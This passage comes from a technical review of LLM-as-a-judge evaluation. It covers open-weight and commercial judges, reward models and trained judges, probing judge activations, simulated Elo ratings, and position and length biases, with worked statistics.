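| 32 billion | 0.48 ± 0.006 | 0.90 ± 0.05 |
| 72 billion | 0.50 ± 0.006 | 0.88 ± 0.07 |

Human agreement is an average over 6,500 single verdicts, so each one adds information about the judge. Its standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 6,500), or 0.006, as in the table. The two-point gap between the largest judges is more than two standard errors of the difference. The rank correlation reduces the same verdicts to 26 win rates, one per ranked model, each from 250 prompts. Each win rate has a standard error of about three points, so models closer together than that can easily swap ranks. The correlation then fluctuates by 0.05 or more, which hides any difference between the 32- and 72-billion-parameter judges.

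Using more prompts makes the win rates more precise and so raises the rank correlation, whereas a judge's average agreement with humans does not depend on the number of verdicts. Measuring human agreement also requires only votes on existing answers, while computing a rank correlation requires the judge to grade every model on every prompt. The researchers estimate that their search cost about $2,100 and that searching by ranking models would have cost about $2 million, though the second figure is based on GPT-4's prices.

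The judge that agrees most with human raters may not produce the best ranking of models. Salinas and colleagues had their tuned judges rank 20 models on Arena-Hard and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's Elo ratings. The medium judge's correlation was 0.93 and the large judge's was 0.86, although the large judge had agreed more with human raters. Arena-Hard's own judge, GPT-4, reached 0.90. The standard deviations range from 0.05 to 0.09, so none of the three is clearly ahead.

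### JudgeArena's comparison of open and commercial judges

Lushtaku and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer judges. They took LMArena-140K, a published set of votes from Chatbot Arena, and drew 100 English prompts for each of the 20 models with the most votes. All judges in the table used JudgeArena's two-score prompt, except Skywork-Critic, an open-weight model trained to judge. Brackets show 95% intervals.

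| Judge | Weights | Cohen's kappa | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 0.17 (0.14–0.20) | 0.72 (0.36–0.91) |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Open | 0.15 (0.12–0.18) | 0.69 (0.29–0.92) |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Open | 0.14 (0.11–0.17) | 0.67 (0.28–0.87) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 0.13 (0.10–0.16) | 0.78 (0.47–0.92) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Open | 0.12 (0.09–0.15) | 0.75 (0.41–0.93) |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | Open | 0.08 (0.05–0.11) | 0.48 (0.03–0.80) |
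| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Commercial | 0.17 (0.13–0.20) | 0.73 (0.37–0.91) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Commercial | 0.11 (0.08–0.14) | 0.75 (0.39–0.91) |

Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, matches the better of the two commercial judges. The researchers describe their open configurations as matching or outperforming commercial judges, but they compared them only with cheap commercial models, so the table doesn't show how Gemma would compare with OpenAI's or Google's strongest. The Spearman intervals are too wide to distinguish any two judges.

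The kappas are all low. If each side picks each answer half the time and there are no ties, a kappa of 0.17 means agreement on just under 59% of comparisons. The 20 models are strong and similar in quality, so people also find it hard to choose between their answers. When the researchers judged 200 English and French comparisons themselves, their kappa with the original voters was 0.2. That is higher than every kappa in the table, although they write that the judges outperform it. With only 200 comparisons, the 95% interval for the researchers' kappa would be roughly 0.06 to 0.34, so the result doesn't show whether the researchers or the judges agreed more with the voters.

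Judges also differ in the languages they can handle. Lushtaku and colleagues tested three open-weight judges on up to 200 comparisons per language, in every language for which they had at least 100. In three languages the interval for kappa included zero, meaning that the agreement might be no better than chance. JudgeArena, which supports 33 languages, excludes these three by default. With so few votes per language, a judge can fail this test because it is bad at the language or because the sample is too small, so exclusion means that nobody has yet shown the judge to work in that language. The language of the instructions seems to matter less. Translating the judge's prompt into Arabic, Polish, Ukrainian and Chinese changed the win rates in those languages by at most two points.

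### Eight open models under one judge

As a case study, the researchers had Gemma 4 31B compare answers from eight small open models with each benchmark's reference answers. They showed it each pair in only one order and did not ask for an explanation. The eight models are all fully open except Qwen3.5-9B and Tiny Aya, which are only open-weight. The table gives win rates in percent, with simulated Elo ratings in the last column.

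| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Arena-Hard v2.0 | MT-Bench | Polish | Chinese | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (thinking) | 78 | 81 | 50 | 85 | 41 | 57 | about 1100 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 54 | 53 | 15 | 71 | 6 | 23 | 886 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 44 | 51 | 13 | 63 | 3 | 20 | 854 |
| SmolLM3-3B (thinking) | 28 | 24 | 4 | 37 | 2 | 14 | 643 |
| Tiny Aya 3.35B | 15 | 20 | 2 | 32 | 3 | 12 | 600 |
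| Apertus-8B | 9 | 13 | 2 | 17 | 2 | 13 | 586 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 9 | 7 | 1 | 18 | 2 | 10 | 499 |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 357 |

Qwen3.5-9B ranks first on every benchmark, and on AlpacaEval it beats the 2023 version of GPT-4 on more than three-quarters of the prompts. The two Olmo models follow, well ahead of the rest. The choice of benchmark matters more for the weaker models. The bottom five win between 1% and 28% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, but only 0% to 4% on Arena-Hard v2.0, which uses much stronger reference answers, mostly from OpenAI's o3-mini. When the reference answers nearly always win, a developer can learn little about which of two weak models is better.

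The reference model can also change the order of stronger models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) uses the open-weight Qwen3-235B as the judge and compares the ranking from a single reference model with the ranking from comparing every model with every other. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.965 with GPT-4.5 as the reference (about 98% of pairs in the same order) and 0.835 with GPT-4.1 nano (about 92%). The choice of reference is a smaller problem than the judge's disagreement with human raters. Averaged over reference models, tau with the human ranking was only 0.415 (about 71%).

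Some of the case study's figures should be read with caution. The EuroLLM models can read and write only 4,096 tokens at a time, so the researchers had to truncate about 5% of their prompts, and 24% of EuroLLM-1.7B's answers reached the output limit. The reference answers for the Polish and Chinese prompts come from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge, Gemma, is also a Google model. If Gemma favors answers from other Google models, all eight win rates for those prompts are too low. To check the method, the researchers also tested Qwen3.5 models ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Win rates rose with each increase in size on all benchmarks except MT-Bench and m-Arena-Hard.

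### Simulated Elo ratings

Elo ratings do not depend on a single reference model. To rate a new model, JudgeArena has it answer prompts from a published set of Chatbot Arena votes, and the judge compares its answers with those the site's models gave at the time. The program then fits Bradley–Terry strengths jointly to these verdicts and the site visitors' votes on the older models. The ratings in the case study used 1,000 judged comparisons per model. No one has to recruit raters, but the method depends on votes that people have already cast.

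The fit uses the judge's probabilities and not just its choice of winner. Let p be the judge's probability that B is better, and q the probability that the current strengths imply. The program looks for the strengths that minimize the sum, over all comparisons, of

−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

Soft labels allow p to take any value between 0 and 1, while an ordinary vote sets it to one or the other. Scores of 10 and 9 give the winner 0.57, and scores of 10 and 1 give it 0.94, so a narrow preference separates the two ratings much less than a clear one. If one model beat another by the same number of points on every prompt, the fit would put them about 52 Elo points apart for each point of difference (0.3 × 400 / ln 10). The spread of the ratings thus depends partly on the sharpness constant, and changing it would stretch or compress the scale even if the verdicts stayed the same.

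To test the method, Lushtaku and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B judge 2,000 comparisons among 20 models in place of human voters. The resulting ratings differed from those based on human votes by an average of 54 points per model. Soft labels produced a clearly smaller error than fitting the same judge's verdicts as plain wins and losses.

Suppose two models are equally good, but the simulation rates one correctly and the other 54 points too high. The ratings then predict that the overrated model wins 1 / (1 + 10^(−54/400)) of the time, or about 58%, when it should win half the time. Both ratings can be wrong, in the same direction or in opposite ones, so the error in the gap between two models may be smaller or larger than 54 points.

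By that standard, the simulated ratings clearly separate Qwen3.5-9B from Olmo-3-7B-Think, but not Olmo-3-7B-Think from Olmo-3-7B, which are 32 points apart, or Tiny Aya from Apertus-8B, which are 14 points apart. The 54-point figure also comes from strong recent models. The weaker models in the case study are rated hundreds of points lower, and no one has measured the error in that range.

### Replacing a commercial judge with an open-weight one

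Several studies ran a commercial judge and an open-weight one on the same answers. Open-weight judges replace commercial ones well when they have something to check the answers against. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to score answers to questions about a source text, which the judge could see. On 2,000 answers, the scores of the open-weight Qwen3-32B had a Spearman correlation of 0.878 with those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Qwen3-32B agreed about as closely with another open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B (0.881). These correlations measure agreement on individual answers, not on the ranking of whole models.

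*ExpertLongBench* (2025) scores long professional documents against checklists written by experts. The researchers replaced GPT-4o as the judge with several open-weight models and measured how closely their scores matched GPT-4o's. Qwen2.5-72B was the closest single judge. Three smaller models had average correlations with GPT-4o of 0.65, 0.78 and 0.80, and a majority vote among them reached 0.82. Agreement was lowest on the hardest tasks, for which the researchers recommend a larger judge. Because they treated GPT-4o's scores as correct, a judge that avoided one of GPT-4o's mistakes would have been rated lower.

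Very small judges can be enough when they have a reference answer. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual lists, a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters gave 9,045 answers scores similar to those from the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Checking a list against a key is much easier than deciding which of two essays a reader would prefer, a task on which judges of that size had trouble beating the length rule.

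Model rankings depend more on the choice of judge when the leading models have close scores. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compares seven models as assistants for questions about student policies. Both GPT-5.4, itself a candidate, and Qwen3.5-397B, which the researchers used through a hosted service, ranked GPT-5.4 first. The two judges' rankings of the other six models had a Spearman correlation of 0.886, which means that two pairs of neighbors changed places. *ProactBench* (2026) tests whether a model offers useful help that the user did not ask for. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score with GPT-5.4 as the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B came first when Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, judged the same answers to 50 dialogues. Qwen3.5-397B also came first with the commercial Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, so the change had more to do with using a judge from outside OpenAI than with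 using an open-weight one. In the category where GPT-5.5 had been furthest ahead, it kept its lead under all three judges.

When two judges disagree, only human labels can show which to trust, and the commercial judge is not always the better one. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) had models translate English requirements into logical formulas. Six judges then decided whether each formula meant the same as an expert's. Two experts labeled 599 of the formulas, deliberately including many on which the judges disagreed. The open-weight Llama 3.3 70B agreed most with the experts, with a kappa of 0.59, while GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.24. GPT-5.4 and the similar GPT-5.2 often rejected formulas that only used a different name for something. In the labeled cases where both of them rejected a formula that Llama accepted,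 the experts sided with Llama 160 times and with the OpenAI models 26 times.

The choice of judge also affected the study's main comparison, between a small open-weight model the researchers had trained for the task and GPT-5.4 with a few examples in its prompt. The two were level when Llama was the judge. The small model led by five points on average across all six judges, which would be significant by the usual standard (p = 0.03). Aruta and colleagues attribute that lead to the stricter judges' errors and treat the two systems as equal.

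## Models trained to judge

A general-purpose model judges with skills it learned for other tasks, but developers can also train a model specifically to judge, usually starting from an open-weight chat model. Some of these judges, called reward models, output a single number for each answer, while others write a verdict, often with reasons. Both kinds learn from labeled examples of better and worse answers, so a developer who wants to avoid human raters and commercial models has to check where the labels came from.

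### Scalar reward models

To build a reward model, developers usually take a chat model and replace the part that predicts the next token with a part that outputs one number, r. The training data consists of prompts with two answers each, one chosen and one rejected. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard method, which uses the Bradley–Terry model:

P(chosen is better) = e^(r_chosen) / (e^(r_chosen) + e^(r_rejected))

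Training adjusts the model to minimize the average, over all pairs, of

loss = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

which is the same as −log P. If the chosen answer gets 2 and the rejected one gets 1, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, P is 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. As with Elo ratings, only the difference between the scores matters. The model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect the result.

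The labels may come from people, as in HelpSteer3, which has 40,500 comparisons with feedback written by people. *RRC* (2026) used it to train both reward models and judges that write out their assessments. Larger sets combine labels from people and models. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people labeled some pairs, and model judges guided by those labels extended the set to 40 million pairs, of which 26 million passed curation. The researchers used the data to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

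Open-weight reward models can also be trained using labels from a commercial model. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model, was trained on about 80,000 pairs of answers. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that GPT-4o rated how much better the chosen answer in each pair was than the rejected one, and that these ratings determined each pair's weight in training.

Malik and colleagues trained many reward models to see what improves them. For every starting model, combining two preference datasets worked better than using either alone. The starting model mattered most in math, where reward models built on Qwen2.5 7B beat ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

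### Written judges that learned from GPT-4

The first well-known judge models that write out their verdicts date from 2023, and most learned from a commercial model's judgments. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) lists where each judge's training data came from. PandaLM is a LLaMA model fine-tuned (trained further) on GPT-3.5's choices. JudgeLM and Prometheus learned from GPT-4's verdicts, and GPT-4 also wrote the prompts and answers in Prometheus's training data. Auto-J was trained on comparisons labeled by people, although *Self-Judge* (Ye and Ng, 2024) describes it as distilled from GPT-4.

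To make JudgeLM, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) collected 105,000 prompts and answers from 11 open models. They had GPT-4 score both answers in random pairs and explain the scores. They then trained Vicuna models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters to reproduce the scores and explanations. JudgeLM writes the scores first, so a developer who doesn't need explanations can stop it there. The smallest version judged 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight A100 graphics processors.

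The researchers changed the training data to address three weaknesses. They added copies of examples with the two answers swapped, so that position would affect the model's judgments less. They added reference answers to supply facts the model lacked. A judge trained only with references did badly without them, and one trained only without references did badly when given them, so the researchers also removed the reference from a random subset of the examples.

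JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4 on more than 90% of comparisons, and the paper notes that human raters on MT-Bench agreed with one another at most 82% of the time. But JudgeLM was trained on 100,000 of GPT-4's verdicts, whereas the raters were not trained to match one another. Its agreement rate shows that a small model can copy GPT-4's verdicts, including any mistakes in them.

Prometheus scores a single answer against a written criterion. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) added pairwise comparison in *Prometheus 2*. Across eight benchmarks, their judge agreed with people and commercial judges more than any other open judge they tested did.

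### Training without human or commercial verdicts

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) create labeled pairs of answers without asking anyone which answer is better. They deliberately generate one answer to be worse, so they know the label in advance. The method starts from Llama 3 70B and uses only open-weight models.

1. Mixtral, another open-weight model, sorts prompts from a public collection of real conversations into categories. The researchers keep 20,582 that call for reasoning.
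2. Mixtral answers each prompt in the usual way. This becomes the better answer.
3. Mixtral writes a similar prompt that asks for something slightly different, and answers that one well. For a prompt about boiling an egg, the altered prompt might be about frying one. The result is fluent but should be a poor answer to the original prompt.
4. A judge compares the two answers 15 times, writing out its reasoning each time. A program keeps one output with the right verdict, chosen at random, and drops the pair if there is none.
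5. The researchers fine-tune the original Llama 3 70B on the outputs they kept. The new judge then repeats step 4, and the cycle starts again.

Mixtral also acts as the judge in the first round, since the trained judge doesn't exist yet. A better judge reaches the right verdict on more of the hard pairs, so the researchers expect the training set to grow each round.

After five rounds, accuracy on RewardBench, a set of pairs with one good and one bad answer, had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%. Training the same model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 human annotations, gave 85.6%. The largest gain was in a category of difficult chat prompts, from 58.9% to 84.2%. Some of the bad answers in that category also come from slightly altered prompts, so the judge had trained on similar examples. Accuracy on reasoning rose by only 2.5 points.

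Agreement with human raters on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% before training to 78.9% after five rounds, fluctuating without a trend in between. There was little room to improve, since GPT-4 reached only 79.1%. The judge improved more on HelpSteer2's human ratings, from 65.5% to 71.0%.

Ye and Ng use reference answers instead of deliberately bad ones. They have a model score its own answers against the reference, then correct each score using a measure of how close the answer is in meaning to the reference. The judge learns to predict these scores without seeing the reference. Its ranking of 95 models had a Kendall's tau of 0.63 with GPT-4's, so the two rankings put about 82% of pairs in the same order. The method needs no judgments from commercial models, but at least one of the models Ye and Ng used was trained on GPT-3.5's responses.

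### Judges that learn to reason before the verdict

Self-Taught Evaluators learn by imitating explanations that led to the right verdict. A judge trained with reinforcement learning needs no explanations to imitate. It writes its reasoning and a verdict several times for the same pair, and a program gives a reward whenever the verdict matches the label. Training makes the rewarded outputs more likely.

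Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, applied this to prompts with checkable answers and to open-ended ones by turning each into a judging task with a known correct verdict. The judges learned to list criteria, compare answers with a reference answer they wrote themselves, and recheck whether an answer was correct. J1 beat OpenAI's o1-mini and, on some benchmarks, the larger open-weight DeepSeek-R1. Salinas and colleagues had found that asking untrained judges to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict lowered their agreement with raters. The two results are compatible because the untrained judges had not practised reasoning their way to a correct verdict.

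Reinforcement learning does not guarantee a better judge than other kinds of training. *RM-OPD* (2026) compares judges with 7 billion parameters on 16 subsets of several benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, averaged 66.3%. JudgeLRM, trained with reinforcement learning, averaged 67.4%, while two other trained judges, CompassJudger-2 and RISE-Judge, averaged 72.5% and 74.1%. The paper's own judge averaged highest, at 75.4%, but on one set of safety comparisons it scored 73.9%, below the general-purpose model's 78.4%.

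### RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 because leading models were scoring too close to the top of the first version. It has about 1,870 prompts in six categories, and each prompt normally has one good answer and three bad ones. A judge must pick the good one, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are real user requests that had not been published before, which lowers the risk of contamination.

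The researchers determined the right answers differently in each category. Programs checked whether answers followed precise instructions, two models had to agree on whether an answer was factually accurate, and the researchers checked every math problem by hand. For general requests, they used the altered-prompt method to produce bad answers. A sixth category, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and tests whether a judge ranks all of them above the wrong ones without strongly favoring one. The benchmark mostly measures whether a judge can tell good answers from faulty ones, and to a lesser extent whether it can predict which of two good answers people would prefer.

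JudgeBench is narrower, pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one on difficult questions in areas such as math, reasoning and code. When Malik and colleagues published their results in 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash led RewardBench 2 with 77.2%, just ahead of the open reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B (76.7%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (76.5%). Newer open judges have since passed all three. The table gives scores in percent from *Skill-RM* (2026).

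| Judge | Kind | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Open reward model | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Skill-RM, on Qwen3.5 122B | Open model with a set of judging instructions | 82.9 | 85.2 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | Open reward model | 76.5 | 70.2 |
| RM-R1, 32B | Open reasoning judge | 71.0 | 56.1 |
| RRM, 32B | Open reasoning judge | 70.1 | 76.0 |
| RationaleRM, 30B | Open reasoning judge | not given | 82.0 |
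| GPT-4o | Commercial | 64.9 | 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Commercial | 64.7 | 64.8 |

An 8-billion-parameter reward model ranks first on RewardBench 2, ahead of a much larger model given detailed instructions, so training can make up for a large difference in size. The reasoning judges do relatively better on JudgeBench, where working through the problem helps, though RM-R1 scores barely above chance there. The two commercial models in these comparisons date from 2024, so the open judges' lead may not hold against commercial models from 2026.

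Some judges write a list of criteria, or rubric, before deciding. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports average scores across five of RewardBench 2's categories. Rubric-ARM-8B, which was made to judge with rubrics it writes, scored 60.8% with them and 62.0% without them. The general-purpose Qwen3-8B scored 57.0% without a rubric.

A judge could do well on RewardBench 2 partly by favoring answers of the right length. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained a simple classifier on only the lengths of the answers, and it identified the better answer in 96% of the benchmark's pairs. The same method got 52% on JudgeBench, which makes JudgeBench the safer test in this respect.

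RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is for choosing among answers. Malik and colleagues had a Tülu 3 model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models picked the one it scored highest. The quality of the picks correlated with the RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. The scores are much worse at predicting which reward model will work best in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also found that the most accurate judge on a fixed test need not give the best rewards.

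### Reading a judge's activations and probabilities

Before writing a verdict, a judge model turns the text into lists of numbers called activations at every layer, then computes next-token probabilities. Only someone who runs the judge from its weights can read the activations and the full set of probabilities.

The probabilities a judge gives to each score can distinguish answers that receive the same written score. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 5 and gives a probability of 0.6 to "4" and 0.4 to "5". It will usually write 4, but the average weighted by probability is 4.4. Another answer with 0.9 on "4" and 0.1 on "3" would also usually get a 4, but its average is 3.9.

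To use the activations, a developer runs the judge on pairs of answers that people have labeled, saves the activations and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from them, without changing the judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram did this with 50 open-weight judges on LLMBar, a benchmark with pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, averaged over both orders of the answers, while probes on their activations reached 84.6%.

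Much of that improvement came from length, since choosing the shorter answer in each pair is correct 79.9% of the time. When the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels. The activations thus contained useful information about quality that the verdicts did not reflect.

The gains were small where surface features don't reveal the answer. The probes reached 54.8% on JudgeBench, compared with 54.5% for verdicts averaged over both orders, and 63.1% compared with 61.6% on Chatbot Arena votes. They brought no gain when judges scored single answers against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest trying a probe when length alone predicts at least 75% of the labels.

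Probes need human labels, which a developer could also use to fine-tune the judge. With 3,349 labels, a probe on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model reached 75.3% accuracy. Fine-tuning the whole model lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 65.9%, but the researchers had not adjusted the fine-tuning settings. In a separate comparison, LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, raised accuracy from 55.0% to 72.4%, while a probe with as many labels reached only 63.4%.

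Small models may be enough to imitate a larger judge. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to predict the scores that DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, gave to answers to math and science questions. The probes typically had fewer than 100 training examples of each score. Their F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, was 80–90% for separating high scores from low ones and 50–60% for predicting the exact score from 1 to 5. No people labeled these answers, so the results show only how well the probes copy DeepSeek-V3.

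### The dispute over generality

Huang and colleagues published the final version of their study in 2025. They argue that a fine-tuned judge becomes a classifier for one task, which does well on data like its training data and worse elsewhere. The 2024 version has the detailed results, in percent:

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | MT-Bench | LLMBar, four misleading sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
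| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 48.7 | 23–47 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 55.2 | 17–43 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 51.7 | 21–47 |
| Prometheus 13B | 54.2 | 45.3 | 53.2 | 17–33 (7B version) |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 66.9 | 64–77 |

JudgeLM nearly matches GPT-4 on JudgeLM's own test, where GPT-4 wrote the answer key, but trails it by 18 points on MT-Bench. Prometheus was trained to score single answers, so the researchers had it score each answer separately and then compared the scores. When asked to compare two answers directly, it got 24.6% on JudgeLM's test. New instructions also had little effect on the judges. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept their usual output format when a prompt told them to explain first, and Auto-J and Prometheus did about as well with their original prompts as with prompts about a specific quality such as toxicity.

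Huang and colleagues also trained DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, as a plain classifier on JudgeLM's data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, almost as high as JudgeLM itself. This supports their view that the judge had learned a narrow task. Auto-J is a partial exception, since it beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test.

These judges date from 2023 and have at most 13 billion parameters, so the study's results may not hold for newer ones. Something other than fine-tuning could explain the low LLMBar scores, since Mukherjee and Sitaram's 50 judges, from many model families, also averaged below chance on that benchmark.

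*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tests whether judges stay accurate as the models they evaluate improve. The researchers collected right and wrong answers to math problems with known solutions from two groups of models. The older, weaker group solved 17–26% of the problems and the newer, stronger group 42–50%. Judges compared a right and a wrong answer from the same model and had to pick the right one in both orders. The researchers trained three open-weight models as judges on each group's answers, using three training methods.

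All nine judges trained on answers from older, weaker models scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on answers from newer, stronger models. Part of this drop may be because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. But outdated training data also contributed, since judges trained on the newer models' answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on the same test. These newer judges remained usable on the older models' answers, where they scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the older judges. For two of the three models, updating an older judge with the newer answers worked about as well as training from scratch.

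Judges had more trouble with new questions, scoring up to 10.2 points lower on them than on new answers to questions from their training data. A developer who trains a judge should therefore expect to retrain it, and should test it on questions it has not trained on. The study covers problems with a single right answer, so these losses may be larger or smaller for open-ended chat.

One response to the criticism that trained judges are too narrow is to train them on a wider range of tasks. For *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), Salesforce researchers collected 2.5 million examples of five kinds of judging, including comparing pairs, scoring single answers and checking individual steps of a solution. They trained models of 8 and 20 billion parameters by repeatedly fine-tuning them on their own correct outputs, without reinforcement learning. The larger model beat specialized open judges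 with more than 70 billion parameters. These results answer the objection that a judge can learn only one format, but they are weaker evidence about matters of taste because the data focuses on reasoning. In JudgeArena's test on human votes, the trained judge Skywork-Critic had the lowest agreement, measured by kappa.

*Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (2026) is by Together AI, a company that sells fine-tuning. It reports that fine-tuning raised the accuracy of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from 57.9% to 62.6%, compared with 61.6% for the commercial GPT-5.2. The test had 297 examples, so the tuned model got three more right than GPT-5.2. Qwen3 235B scored 62.6% without tuning and 61.3% after it.

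The scoring also put GPT-5.2 at a disadvantage, because Together AI ran each comparison in both orders and counted ties as failures. GPT-5.2 had 71 ties, but when it picked a winner it was right 81% of the time, against 75% for the untuned Qwen3. The four untuned judges averaged only 10% on the benchmark's general requests. In Malik and colleagues' results, every leading judge scored about 73% or more on those requests, with a harder four-way choice. Such a large gap suggests a fault in Together AI's setup. The training and test examples also both came from RewardBench 2, so the test didn't measure how the tuned judge would do on unfamiliar data.

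## Biases in judges' verdicts and how they are reduced

Using more prompts reduces the effect of a judge's random errors, but not of its biases. Suppose two models are equally good, but a judge's preference for long answers gives the wordier one a win rate of 55%. Increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 5,000 only narrows the 95% interval around that figure, from about 51–59% to about 54–56%. To reduce the bias, a developer has to change the judge, what it reads or how a program counts its verdicts.

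### Position

A judge that reads two answers in one prompt may favor one because of its position. Developers measure this by submitting each pair in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) tested open-weight judges from four model families this way, using 194 prompts. Swapping the order changed the winner for 55.4% of pairs overall. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma 2, 53.4% for Yi 1.5, 47.3% for Llama 3.1 and 42.1% for Qwen 2.5.

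Some reversals are random. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability p, independently in each order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Random error alone therefore can't explain Gemma's reversal rate. If a judge instead ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q, its verdict reverses whenever it picks the same position twice, with probability q² + (1 − q)². Under this assumption, Gemma's rate implies a q of about 0.88. For Llama and Qwen, the reversals could come from random error, a milder position bias or both.

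In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found almost no position bias in five judges, including the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. But the test used pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. A judge can pass it by calling identical answers a tie, and may still favor one position when the answers differ and the choice is hard.

Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts stops position from helping either model. If a judge always picks the first answer, each model wins once and the pair counts as a tie, which doesn't show which answer is better. A developer who used Gemma 2 as a judge this way would need twice as many verdicts and get ties on nearly four pairs in five.

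Swapping the order of the answers still usually helps. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 open-weight judges on eight benchmarks and found that averaging the verdicts from both orders raised agreement with human labels from 57.7% to 62.5%. On LLMBar's misleading pairs, however, it lowered agreement from 48.3% to 45.6%, because position bias had partly masked the judges' preference for longer answers.

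How reversals are scored also affects the result. Soumik recorded a tie whenever the two orders disagreed. On MT-Bench, where raters can also declare ties, this raised Llama's agreement with them from 65% to 68%, a gain that could be due to chance. On LLMBar, one answer is always better, so every tie counted as an error and Llama's agreement fell from 66.5% to 60.0%. Giving half credit for ties would probably avoid much of that loss. Adding a rubric and step-by-step reasoning to the swapped prompts raised Llama's agreement to 69.5% on MT-Bench but lowered it to 53.5% on LLMBar.

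### Length

To measure length bias, Soumik made 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the longer answer minus the share on which it picks the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score of the five judges, at 0.44. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. The direction of the bias varies between judges, so a developer has to test the particular judge.

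The best-known correction dates from 2024 and applies to AlpacaEval, which then used GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the reference model. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

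P(model m beats reference b) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL / σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

The function logistic(z) is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The first term is the general difference in quality between the two models. In the second term, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect for this model. The tanh function levels off, so once the difference in length is large, increasing it further has little effect. The third term accounts for the difficulty of each prompt, γ_x, since a model may do better against the reference on some prompts than on others.

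After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all prompts. Suppose the length term for one prompt is 0.6 and the other two terms add up to −0.4. The regression gives a win probability of logistic(0.2), or 55%. Without the length term, it is logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model would probably have lost if its answer had been no longer than the reference.

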